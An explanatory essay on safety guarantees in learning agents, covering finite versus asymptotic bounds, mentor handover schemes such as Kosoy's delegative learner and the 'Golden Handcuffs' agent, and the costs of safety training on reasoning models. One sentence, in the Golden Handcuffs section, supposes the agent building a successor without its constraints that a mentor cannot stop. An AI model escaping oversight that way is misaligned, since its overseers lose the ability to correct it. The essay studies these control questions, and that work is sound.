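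The proof relies on a hypothetical reward. Suppose the agent has tried some plan 100 times with poor results and gives it up for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the highest possible reward forever after the 101st attempt. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can't give up, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. So in any situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries every plan infinitely often. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving m attempts is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^m, which approaches zero as m grows.

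The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a way of earning close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem doesn't need this assumption for agents already proved asymptotically optimal, because they try everything anyway.

Like the weakest kind of "no cost" claim, this theorem gives no date, so an agent that its owner retires after a year might never come close to destruction. Incapacitation can also be harmless. If the robot could destroy itself only by falling down the stairwell, a locked door at the top would count as incapacitation. The theorem does establish that a designer can't guarantee eventual optimality in every environment and also have the agent avoid trying dangerous things. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal,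 because it may decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

### Safe with probability 1, or safe by a certain date

Michael Cohen, the first of those three researchers, had asked in a 2019 post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, whether designers could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. He imagined an agent that correctly learns what people want from what it observes. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny chance that they would write that sequence, so nobody can say that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. The agent is presumably still safe asymptotically, because in the long run the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner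 should be able to handle. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays.

One commenter objected to the title because the post's actual point was that nobody yet had concrete results for value learning other than asymptotic safety. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster each year is very safe, even though it isn't safe with probability 1, and it may be far safer next year than a system that is safe only in the limit. The commenter suggested a guarantee that, with at least a given probability, the agent is within a given distance of the best performance by round T. Kosoy replied that her own method, delegative reinforcement learning, was already safe "not just asymptotically".

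### Handing over to an advisor

Kosoy's learner starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works and how an advisor, such as a human expert, behaves in it. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, giving more probable ones a higher chance, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks that the advisor might take the same action in this state, according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts.
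3. Otherwise it delegates, which means that the advisor chooses the action and the learner watches.
4. It updates the probabilities and deletes any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that destroys long-run value and must take the best action with a probability above some minimum, ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. If no action leads to a trap, for example, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions. Always delegating to the advisor therefore does not guarantee good performance. The advisor shows the learner which actions are safe, but the learner still has to find out which of them are best.

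Kosoy's bound is for a learner that discounts future rewards, so that its effective horizon is h rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, its regret is at most

C·[N⁶·log N·(1/ε + A)·(t + 1)/h]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a reversible mistake can be, and C is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. Kosoy is right that this is more than a statement about the limit, since anyone who knew C could calculate a figure for each sufficiently long horizon.

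But with C = 1, ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, the bound is vacuous until the horizon reaches about 355 million rounds, and it reaches 1% at about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ rounds. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies both horizons by more than 64. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs about ten times as many delegations. The learner also has to know the horizon in advance, because its settings depend on it.

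Kosoy's theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, she suggested extending it by assuming that a baseline policy never strays too far from the best path to get back. Someone objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately. Even if that is true of most actions, a learner that acts millions of times needs it to be true of nearly all of them.

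### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the finite list of hypotheses. Their agent is a version of AIXI, so it considers every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% brings this below −1.

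The agent has one or more trusted mentors, which can be people or other AI systems. In each round t:

1. If the agent's predicted value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it.
3. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

The safety result concerns events that a computer program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + c), where c is a constant, the agent never causes E unless a mentor has caused it first. The proof uses a computable environment that matches the agent's whole history but pays −L forever once E has happened. If E has a short description, that environment has enough weight to make the agent hand over control. The earlier proof works in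 a similar way, but it uses an imagined reward instead of a penalty to show that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything.

This guarantee applies from the first round, so safety doesn't have to wait for the long run. Performance does. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret as of order T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above zero. More precisely, that is a limit on how many of the first T rounds find the agent's prospects worse than the best mentor's by more than a small fixed amount. Leaving out ε, the share of such rounds falls like T^(2/3)/T = T^(−1/3). It reaches 1% when

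T^(−1/3) = 1/100, so T = 100³ = 1 million.

That is only the share of rounds in which the agent lags noticeably. The underlying theorem limits the sum of the squared gaps, so bringing the typical gap itself down to 1% takes 100⁶ (one trillion) rounds.

Both figures leave out the constants, which the paper gives in full. Suppose there is one mentor, L is 1,000, the agent discounts rewards by 1% a round, and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe. The bound is then vacuous until about 2 × 10²⁵ rounds, which would take about 700 million years at a billion rounds a second. This period grows roughly in proportion to L⁶. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the safety theorem requires, and so makes the period about 64 times as long.

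The mentors would also be in charge about 70% of the time at round 1 million, because a long stretch of mentor control begins on average after about 100 rounds of independent action and, with the same discounting, lasts about 230 rounds. Their share falls to 1% only after about 160 trillion rounds. The algorithm's schedule determines this share, so a tighter proof wouldn't reduce it unless it allowed a different schedule. The number of times a mentor has to step in because the predicted value is too low doesn't grow with T, but its upper limit is about 6.9 million with these settings.

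Nobody can run the agent as described, because AIXI isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether the trade-off between safety and performance is practical. The agent also can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it may avoid a harmless outcome that no mentor has achieved. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor may be unable to stop it.

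The performance result compares the agent with its mentors from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count damage already done. Protection against that damage has to come from the safety result, which covers only events that are simple to describe and that the mentors never cause.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must decide when to ask a mentor for help. The learner's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The learner never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

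They first proved that, in the worst case, a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe if the rate at which it asks a mentor for help falls toward zero. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections whose correct actions are unrelated. A wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. If the learner asks for help 1,000 times in 1 million rounds, it has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong there about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

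The learner can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their learner predicts what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random intervals to improve its predictions, and whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. The learner therefore makes few mistakes, and they do little harm because they occur in situations similar to ones where the mentor took the same action. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the added chance of catastrophe shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

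*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to learners that must also earn reward, in environments with traps and no resets. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and chooses their own actions, so a learner that falls into a trap keeps adding regret. Both regret and the number of requests grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. The table shows the resulting bound on requests if every other factor in it is 1.

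| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of rounds with a request, over 1 million rounds | Rounds until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, as it is for a camera image, which takes thousands of numbers to describe. They suggest that giving the learner existing data at the start could improve the bounds a lot.

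For the earlier learner with n = 10, the upper bound on the added chance of catastrophe is proportional to T^(−1/21)·log T, which increases until about 1.3 billion rounds. If the other factors are 1, the bound is still above 100% after 10⁴¹ rounds.

### Does a vanishing rate of requests make safety free?

All these methods seem to support the attractive argument that safety costs the owner nothing in the long run, because the learner asks for help less and less often and the cost of help per round falls to zero. The argument is most convincing where a person is already present, such as a backup driver in an autonomous car or a surgeon overseeing a surgical robot, because answering a few extra questions may then cost very little.

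The total number of requests still grows. In the easiest case in the table, the learner makes about 32,000 requests in 1 million rounds and 1 million in 100 million rounds. If each answer takes a minute, answering 1 million requests takes more than eight years of full-time work.

The helper also has to be available every time, and in the models it always answers before the learner acts. Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 goes unanswered or gets a wrong answer, and that each such failure has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm. If the learner asks for help in 3.2% of 1 million rounds, there are about 32 failures, and the chance of avoiding harm is about 4%. If it asks in only 1% of 100 million rounds, there are about 1,000 failures, and the chance is practically zero. As with exploration, a falling rate of requests isn't enough to prevent harm if the total number keeps growing.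 The helper would have to become more reliable as the number of rounds increases.

Most of the guarantees also take the helper's judgement as given. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so a learner that follows its mentor into a catastrophe has zero regret. They write that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap. In her replies to Cohen, she says she wants to relax this condition because an advanced AI might have to prevent disasters that its advisor couldn't prevent alone.

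The learner also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' learner must measure perfectly how much a new situation differs from earlier ones. Their later paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. If the detector misses a dangerous situation, the learner doesn't ask for help, so even a perfect mentor can't provide it.

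Requests become rare only if situations become familiar. If the warehouse changes so much after every million rounds that old advice no longer applies, the learner has to ask in about 3.2% of rounds in each new period, even in the easiest case, and its total requests grow in proportion to T. The Golden Handcuffs agent can in principle learn a changing environment if some program could generate the changes. But the longer that program is, the less weight the agent gives the true environment, which lengthens the burn-in and raises the limit on how often the mentors have to step in.

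## What can a statement about the limit tell someone with a finite horizon?

Changing the first billion terms of a sequence doesn't affect whether it approaches zero. Approaching zero means that, for any tolerance, every term after some point is within that tolerance of zero. New early terms can delay that point but can't remove it. So if a theorem proves only that a safe learner's average loss approaches zero, we can't infer anything from it about the loss over Zonlex's five years, which contain about 1.8 million rounds.

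Statisticians have the same problem, because they often justify a method by proving what happens as the sample size, n, goes to infinity. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, imagines an estimate that equals 42 for every sample smaller than 10 billion and the standard estimate otherwise. By the usual criteria, this estimate is as good as the standard one. He quotes Lucien Le Cam, a leading theorist of such limits, who wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

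Le Cam thought that limit theorems could only suggest methods, which then had to be checked on the case at hand. He would have preferred to bound the error at each sample size n, but the bounds he could prove were often too crude to use. Theorists of safe learning have the same difficulty. In one experiment that lasted 40,000 rounds, the upper bound on the number of rounds in which CLUCB would play the baseline was 470 million.

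*Nine and sixty ways*, a statistician's blog post, adds that real data exist for only one n in the infinite sequence. Whoever proves the theorem has to choose the rest of the sequence, and the limit is relevant only if they choose sensibly (*Nine and sixty ways*, 2022). Zonlex's plan, an allowed loss of 10% over 1.8 million rounds, belongs to many sequences, and two that are identical at 1.8 million rounds can have opposite limits. In one, the company may lose 10% however long it runs, and the cost of safety per round approaches zero. In the other, it may lose only a fixed sum however long it runs, so it can never explore much.

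Geyer says that limits often work well in practice, though not for the reasons given in the proofs, and that the way to find out whether they do is to simulate. In one of his examples, about how strongly a trait is inherited, the standard theory gave a biased answer with 500 individuals, and he needed simulated data to correct it. With 2,000 individuals, the bias was gone and simulation could not improve the answer.

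### The short run in the philosophy of induction

Philosophers have debated a similar gap since the 1930s as part of David Hume's problem of what justifies using past experience to predict the future. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepts that nobody can prove such predictions true. He compares induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only treatment that could. If the frequency of an event approaches a limit, projecting the frequency observed so far will eventually find it, and if there is no limit, no method can find one.

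The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes an objection that Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour both made, that Reichenbach's argument places almost no restriction on short-run predictions, which are the ones people make. Suppose 800 of the first 1,000 people to eat a certain mushroom died. Reichenbach's rule gives a death rate of 80%. A rule that subtracts 700/n from the observed frequency after n meals gives 10%. After a million meals the two rules differ by only 0.07 percentage points, and they approach the same limit, so Reichenbach's guarantee applies equally to both.

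Reichenbach knew about such rival rules. He replied that his own carried the smallest risk, and that the choice mattered little because all of them reach the same value "if they are sufficiently continued". Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, also thinks that dependence on the long run is not a fatal weakness, because we never know whether we have reached the limit only in the sense that science is open-ended. This is a fair defence of an inquiry that can keep correcting itself, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide tonight whether to eat the mushroom.

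Later philosophers tried to say more about the short run. Formal learning theorists ask which methods reach the truth fastest while changing their answers the fewest times. These criteria rule out many rival rules, but they don't guarantee that a method is close to the truth at any given stage. Gerhard Schurz instead used the mathematics of regret. His method averages the predictions of all available methods, giving more weight to the ones that have done better so far. In the long run it matches the best of them, and theorists can also bound how far behind it may be in the short run. Briesen explains that the short-run result singles out one version of the method from the many that have the same limit.

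Another objection is that trying something new can lead to large losses, which is the whole reason for conservative constraints. Reichenbach advises a man who wants to fish in unexplored waters to cast his net, because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange points out that this advice assumes the man loses nothing by casting the net.

### What each kind of theorem allows

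The same differences matter to a company that has to decide by a certain date. In the table, R(T) is regret after T rounds, and the numbers are invented.

| What the theorem proves | What follows at 10,000 rounds | What a company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit: R(T)/T approaches 0 | Nothing | Rule out an average loss that stays high forever |
| A rate: R(T) ≤ C√T for some unknown C | Nothing, until someone supplies C | Compare methods at very long horizons, and predict how a measured loss might grow |
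| An explicit bound: R(T) ≤ 7√T | The loss is at most 700 | Go ahead, if it can afford to lose 700 |
| The same bound, plus proof that every method loses at least 3√T on some problem | The best possible worst-case guarantee is between 300 and 700 | Also reject any promise to keep the loss below 300 on every problem |

A rate such as O(√T) is also a statement about the limit. It requires only that R(T)/√T stay below some constant once T is large enough, so changing the first billion values of R(T) would not affect whether it holds.

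An explicit upper bound on the loss applies at a given horizon, and if it is small enough, the company can safely go ahead. But a bound of 70,000 instead of 700 isn't a reason to hold back, because the actual loss could still be 50. To reject a method because its loss is too high, the company needs a lower bound or a measurement.

Most lower bounds, including the one Wu and colleagues proved for conservative bandits, show that every learner does badly on some specially chosen problem. A company's own problem may be much easier. When upper and lower bounds match only in rate, as theirs do, the actual values can be hundreds of times apart.

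### Early losses that no learner avoids

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) proved lower bounds on regret in *Explore First, Exploit Next* for every bandit problem, not only hard ones. The bounds show that regret grows almost in proportion to time at first. Suppose one of Zonlex's new pages is poor, and imagine a second problem in which that page is exactly as good as the best one. In the second problem, a learner that judges pages only by their rewards would show the two equally often. After a few rounds, it has too little data to tell which problem it faces, so it must show them almost equally often in the first problem too.

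The length of this phase depends on D, a measure of how much one showing of the poor page reveals about which problem is the real one. With K pages, the learner shows the poor page on average at least half as often as the best one for the first

K/(32D) rounds.

If the rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the two pages differ by Δ, then D = Δ²/2 and the phase lasts at least K/(16Δ²) rounds. This minimum is about 31 rounds for five pages and a gap of 0.1, and 62,500 rounds for 100 pages and a gap of 0.01.

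This theorem doesn't cover Zonlex's conservative learner, because that learner starts by favouring the old page. But its regret also grows steadily at first, while it shows that page.

After the first phase, the learner enters a transition and begins to notice differences. Regret grows like log T only in the last phase. Theorists usually quote this rate for problems with fixed averages. Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may often not reach the last phase, especially with many options.

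Garivier and colleagues also give an example in which the long-run formula greatly overstates the loss. Six options have success rates of 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. A theorem by Lai and Robbins gives a lower bound on regret in the limit. For these rates, the bound is about 16.3·log T, where T is the number of rounds. At 1,000 rounds this is 112, but a learner that chose the worst option every time would lose only 45. Even choosing at random would lose less than the formula gives for about the first 5,200 rounds. The theorem is still correct, because it applies only in the limit. When Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, its regret stayed well below the formula unless T was extremely large.

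### A delay that no better proof can remove

Many of the long burn-in times calculated so far may come from loose proofs, but a constraint can also cause a long delay that is real, as *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) shows. In one version of the paper's problem, a lender chooses among k groups of loan applicants in each round without knowing how profitable each group is on average. The lender may give one group a better chance of a loan than another only if that group is more profitable on average. With high probability, the lender must meet this condition in every round.

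The best policy always meets the fairness condition, since it lends only to the most profitable group, so the condition doesn't reduce profit for a lender that already knows which group that is. But a learner that doesn't yet know which of two groups is better has to give both the same chance. If it can't distinguish group 2 from either group 1 or group 3, it must treat all three alike, even if it is already sure that group 1 is better than group 3. A long chain of similar groups can force it to choose completely at random.

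To prove that this delay is unavoidable, Joseph and colleagues spread the groups' average rewards between about 1/3 and 2/3, so that neighbours are either equal or differ by an amount proportional to 1/k. The argument then has three steps:

1. Detecting a difference of about 1/k takes on the order of k² observations of a group.
2. Until the learner has them, it must choose among all k groups at random, so each group gets only one round in k.
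3. The learner therefore needs on the order of k × k² = k³ rounds before it can favour anyone.

With k groups, the constrained learner loses at least 1/6 − 1/k per round for on the order of k³ rounds. An unconstrained learner starts to do better than this after about k rounds. Leaving out constants, the delay is 1,000 rounds instead of 10 for 10 groups, and 1 million instead of 100 for 100 groups.

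Without the fairness condition, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(kT). With it, Joseph and colleagues' algorithm achieves √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both grow like √T, so the rate in T alone does not show that the second is k times as large at every horizon.

In some problems where the lender also has information about each applicant, the delay is far longer. Suppose an applicant will repay only if they meet every condition in some unknown subset of d yes-or-no conditions. A fair learner may keep losing at a constant rate for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d. If that number were 2^d, 30 conditions would mean about a billion rounds.

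The lower bound relies on groups that are unusually hard to tell apart, and a lender with two very different groups would wait much less. The bound also doesn't apply to conservative bandits, which have a different constraint. But it does show that a constraint can slow learning considerably even when the best policy already satisfies it. This happens because the learner must be sure that a policy satisfies the constraint before using it, as in Garcelon and colleagues' comparison with an oracle.

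### A good average with a dangerous tail

Expected regret is an average over many imagined runs, which is another kind of long run. The philosopher Charles Peirce described someone who must pick a card from one of two packs and hopes for a red one. He thought the person should choose the pack with more red cards, even though, as *The short run* quotes him, the risk "cannot be repeated". A company that deploys a learner once similarly wants good odds for that run, and low expected regret doesn't ensure them.

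Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret in the long run. They proved that, under conditions that cover most continuous reward distributions, the probability of a large regret falls only slowly with its size:

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x up to some fixed fraction of T. Over a million rounds, the chance of losing more than 10,000 would then be about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing more than 100,000 about 1 in 100,000. These are themselves long-run results, and the symbol ≈ leaves out factors that could be large at a real horizon.

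The average hardly reflects such disasters. A loss of 100,000 with a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds only 1 to expected regret. Someone who cares more about large losses might look at the average of the squared regret instead, which grows at least roughly like T. This is much faster than the square of expected regret. Expected regret grows like log T, so its square grows like (log T)², which is about 190 at a million rounds.

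The trouble usually starts when the best option happens to give poor rewards the first few times. The algorithm then underestimates that option and tries it too rarely to correct the estimate. Even the expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T if the best option's rewards vary more than the designer assumed.

More exploration makes such runs rarer. If the designer doubles the amount of exploration, the probability of a loss greater than x falls to about 1/x², so the chance of losing more than 10,000 drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. But expected regret rises, so anyone who ranked the two versions by their long-run average would choose the more dangerous one.

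### What rates are good for

Rates still identify the quantities that drive the cost, which is often what a designer most needs to know. In the fair lending problem, merging 100 similar groups into 10 would reduce the worst-case delay by a factor of about 1,000. The lender can work this out without knowing the hidden constants, as long as they are the same in both cases. For Zonlex, the proved cost of safety rises in proportion to 1/α, so the manager can see roughly what a stricter limit might do before running any experiment.

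Rates also determine which method loses less over a long enough horizon. Suppose one method loses 1,000√T and another loses T^(5/6). The T^(5/6) method is better for the first billion rounds, but after that the √T method is always better, and its lead keeps growing. A larger constant would postpone the crossover without preventing it. This applies to actual losses, but ranking methods by upper bounds on their losses can mislead, as Garcelon and colleagues found.

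A rate is perhaps most useful for showing that a loss never stops. Deb and colleagues did this for CLUCB's test with preference feedback. The test keeps falling back forever, which could easily be mistaken for a slow start in a short simulation.

A company can combine the two kinds of evidence by simulating its learner at several horizons. If regret grows like √T, four times as many rounds should double the total regret. If the total roughly quadruples, the learner is still in its early phase, and the long-run formula doesn't yet describe it. The simulations should cover a range of plausible problems, since the company doesn't know the true averages. They also estimate regret better than a loose upper bound does. It is a mistake to reject a safe learner because of such a bound, or to assume that its safety adds no regret because of its long-run rate.

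### The benefit of safety fades too

An average over an endless future also makes the benefit of safety disappear. An ordinary learner tends to break a conservative constraint only early on, before it has found good options. After T rounds, a learner with regret of at most C√T has earned at least μ*T − C√T. Zonlex's constraint requires (1 − α)μ0T, so the learner is certain to satisfy it once

T ≥ [C/(μ* − (1 − α)μ0)]².

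If the best page earns 0.6 and the requirement is 0.45, the ordinary learner meets the requirement without any safety mechanism by round 45 if C is 1 and by round 4,445 if C is 10, and it continues to do so afterward. In Deb and colleagues' experiment with preferences, the ordinary learner was below the requirement for only about the first 100 of 10,000 rounds.

Suppose the safety mechanism costs Zonlex 500 in total and prevents 200 rounds below the limit. Over 10,000 rounds, it costs 0.05 a round and protects 2% of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, it costs 0.000005 a round and protects 0.0002% of them. Both figures approach zero, but the company still pays 2.5 for each round it protects. Anyone who calls the mechanism free because its average cost vanishes must, by the same reasoning, call it useless. A sensible comparison uses the total cost and the total benefit over the same period.

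For a conservative constraint, that period is mostly the beginning. This is when Zonlex might run out of cash, and if it goes bankrupt, it can't recover later. In the lending example, fairness mostly benefits early applicants. Someone the lender wrongly turns down in the first month gains nothing from its excellent average ten years later.

The symmetry fails if early harm lasts. A robot that falls down the stairwell in its first week loses reward on every later trip, so the benefit of preventing the fall grows with the horizon, while a one-time loss from preventing it does not.

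It also fails if the most rewarding policy breaks the limit. Suppose the warehouse robot's fastest route involves two bumps per trip and the manager allows one. An ordinary learner that optimizes only for speed will settle on that route and break the limit forever. Enforcing the limit therefore prevents a bump on every trip, but it also makes every trip slower. Regret doesn't include this lost time, because it compares the robot only with the best route the manager allows. A safe learner can therefore have an average regret of zero in the long run and still be permanently slower than an unsafe one.

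## Which parts of the alignment tax are paid once, and which are paid on every use?

The warehouse robot loses a little time on every trip if it avoids the fastest route. If it spends a month repeating its old route to gather evidence, the loss is limited to that month. The term "alignment tax" covers both kinds of loss, but theorems about additive costs apply only to losses that end, like the second.

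Both meanings appear in the term's early history. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, wrote that aligning an advanced AI might add significantly to its development time. The earliest use of "alignment tax" quoted in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. But Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what he wants and making it competent, which would make the AI worse at its work rather than delay its development. The EA Forum, a discussion site, summarises his view as saying that people can either find ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating so that everyone pays it, or develop methods that reduce it.

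Researchers then began to measure the loss of performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits the first such study to Amanda Askell and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates these costs:

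- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

A method can do well on one part of the alignment tax and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which uses a similar division, rates training AIs to have human values as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and not very competitive on date.

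Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost didn't depend on the size of the model, so aligning a model ten times as large would have taken a similar amount of work.

Leike measures lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to do as well as the unaligned one. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, which is a 100% tax. If it needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, Leike calls this a 40% tax. A reader pointed out that the model would have produced one answer to those tasks anyway. Its total computing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%.

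### What the theorems leave out

Suppose a developer spends D on alignment, loses V for each of w days of delay, and then loses p on each of U uses. The total cost is

D + wV + pU,

and the average cost per use is (D + wV)/U + p. Only the first part shrinks as use increases, like a learner's additive cost.

| Tax | Total over U uses | Average per use as U grows | Closest quantity in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
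| Development | D | Approaches 0 | Additive cost |
| Time to deployment | wV | Approaches 0 | Additive cost |
| Performance | pU | Stays at p | The reward that the constraint rules out |

Like the robot's lost time, the performance tax isn't part of regret. Let μ_u be the average reward of the best policy of all and μ_s that of the best allowed policy. Compared with a rival that already uses the best policy of all, a safe learner loses

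T·(μ_u − μ_s) + R(T).

Theorems about safe learning limit R(T). The other term comes from the constraint itself, so learning faster doesn't reduce it. In conservative bandits this term is zero because the best page always satisfies Zonlex's limit. That follows from how theorists set up the problem, so a theorem about conservative bandits is no evidence that a real system's performance tax is zero.

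Even the one-time costs of safety only loosely match the additive term in a regret bound. That term is the reward a learner forgoes while it is already serving customers. A developer pays salaries and waits for test results before the first customer arrives, and regret bounds don't limit that spending or delay. The developer also has to repeat the work for new models, so "once" means once per model at best.

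A performance tax can behave like a one-time cost if the amount of work is fixed. Leike gives the example of using AI systems to do alignment research. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% performance tax would raise that to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases, because the research system doesn't have to compete for customers. Delay would still matter, since alignment research has to keep up with advances in AI. The tax could also compound if it rose sharply with each generation of systems.

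### Two GPU-hours of training, seven points of accuracy

Most measurements of the alignment tax report lost performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with examples of how to refuse them. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, puts short, fixed reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, uses long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and counted how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

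| Version | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training in reasoning | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model trained on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. In both cases, the one-time safety training took less than 15 minutes on eight GPUs, not counting the work of preparing the examples. The accuracy loss continues for as long as the model is used. Over a million questions like those in the tests, the SafeChain version would get about 71,000 fewer right.

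Leike's measure makes the loss easier to compare with a price. Suppose every question is equally hard, repeated attempts are independent, and a free checker always recognises a right answer. The SafeChain version could then match the original reasoning model by making a second attempt on about 29% of questions, which is a 29% tax. The tax for the DirectRefusal version would be about 160%. Real failures cluster on the hardest questions, where another attempt helps less, so the true figures are probably higher. Even 29% is well above the 10% that Leike thinks might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

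The average depends on which tests are included. One of the three, a mathematics contest, has only 30 problems, and without it the average loss from SafeChain is 5.6 points. The loss also varied between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain reduced the accuracy of a DeepSeek model by one point and that of a model called LIMO by eight. LIMO also became no safer, with its harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

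### One-time work that lowers the cost of each use

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain's examples did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because they came from another DeepSeek model. Xie and colleagues tested a related idea on a smaller version of s1.1. They asked the model to rewrite safety examples in its own words, discarded rewrites that failed basic checks, and trained it on the rest.

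Average accuracy on four tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the data once therefore reduced the loss on later uses from 39.3 points to 9.1. It also slightly lowered the share of safe answers, from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another set of examples, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and says existing remedies leave a slight loss. Later results are better. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models for safety and reasoning at the same time. Average accuracy on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the smallest model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8%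 for the middle one, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the largest.

Their method changes the direction of each training step. Let g_s be the direction that most improves safety and g_r the one that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, and the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩/‖g_r‖²)·g_r.

This removes the part of the safety step that would make reasoning worse. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected step is (0, 0.8), which still improves safety but no longer moves against reasoning.

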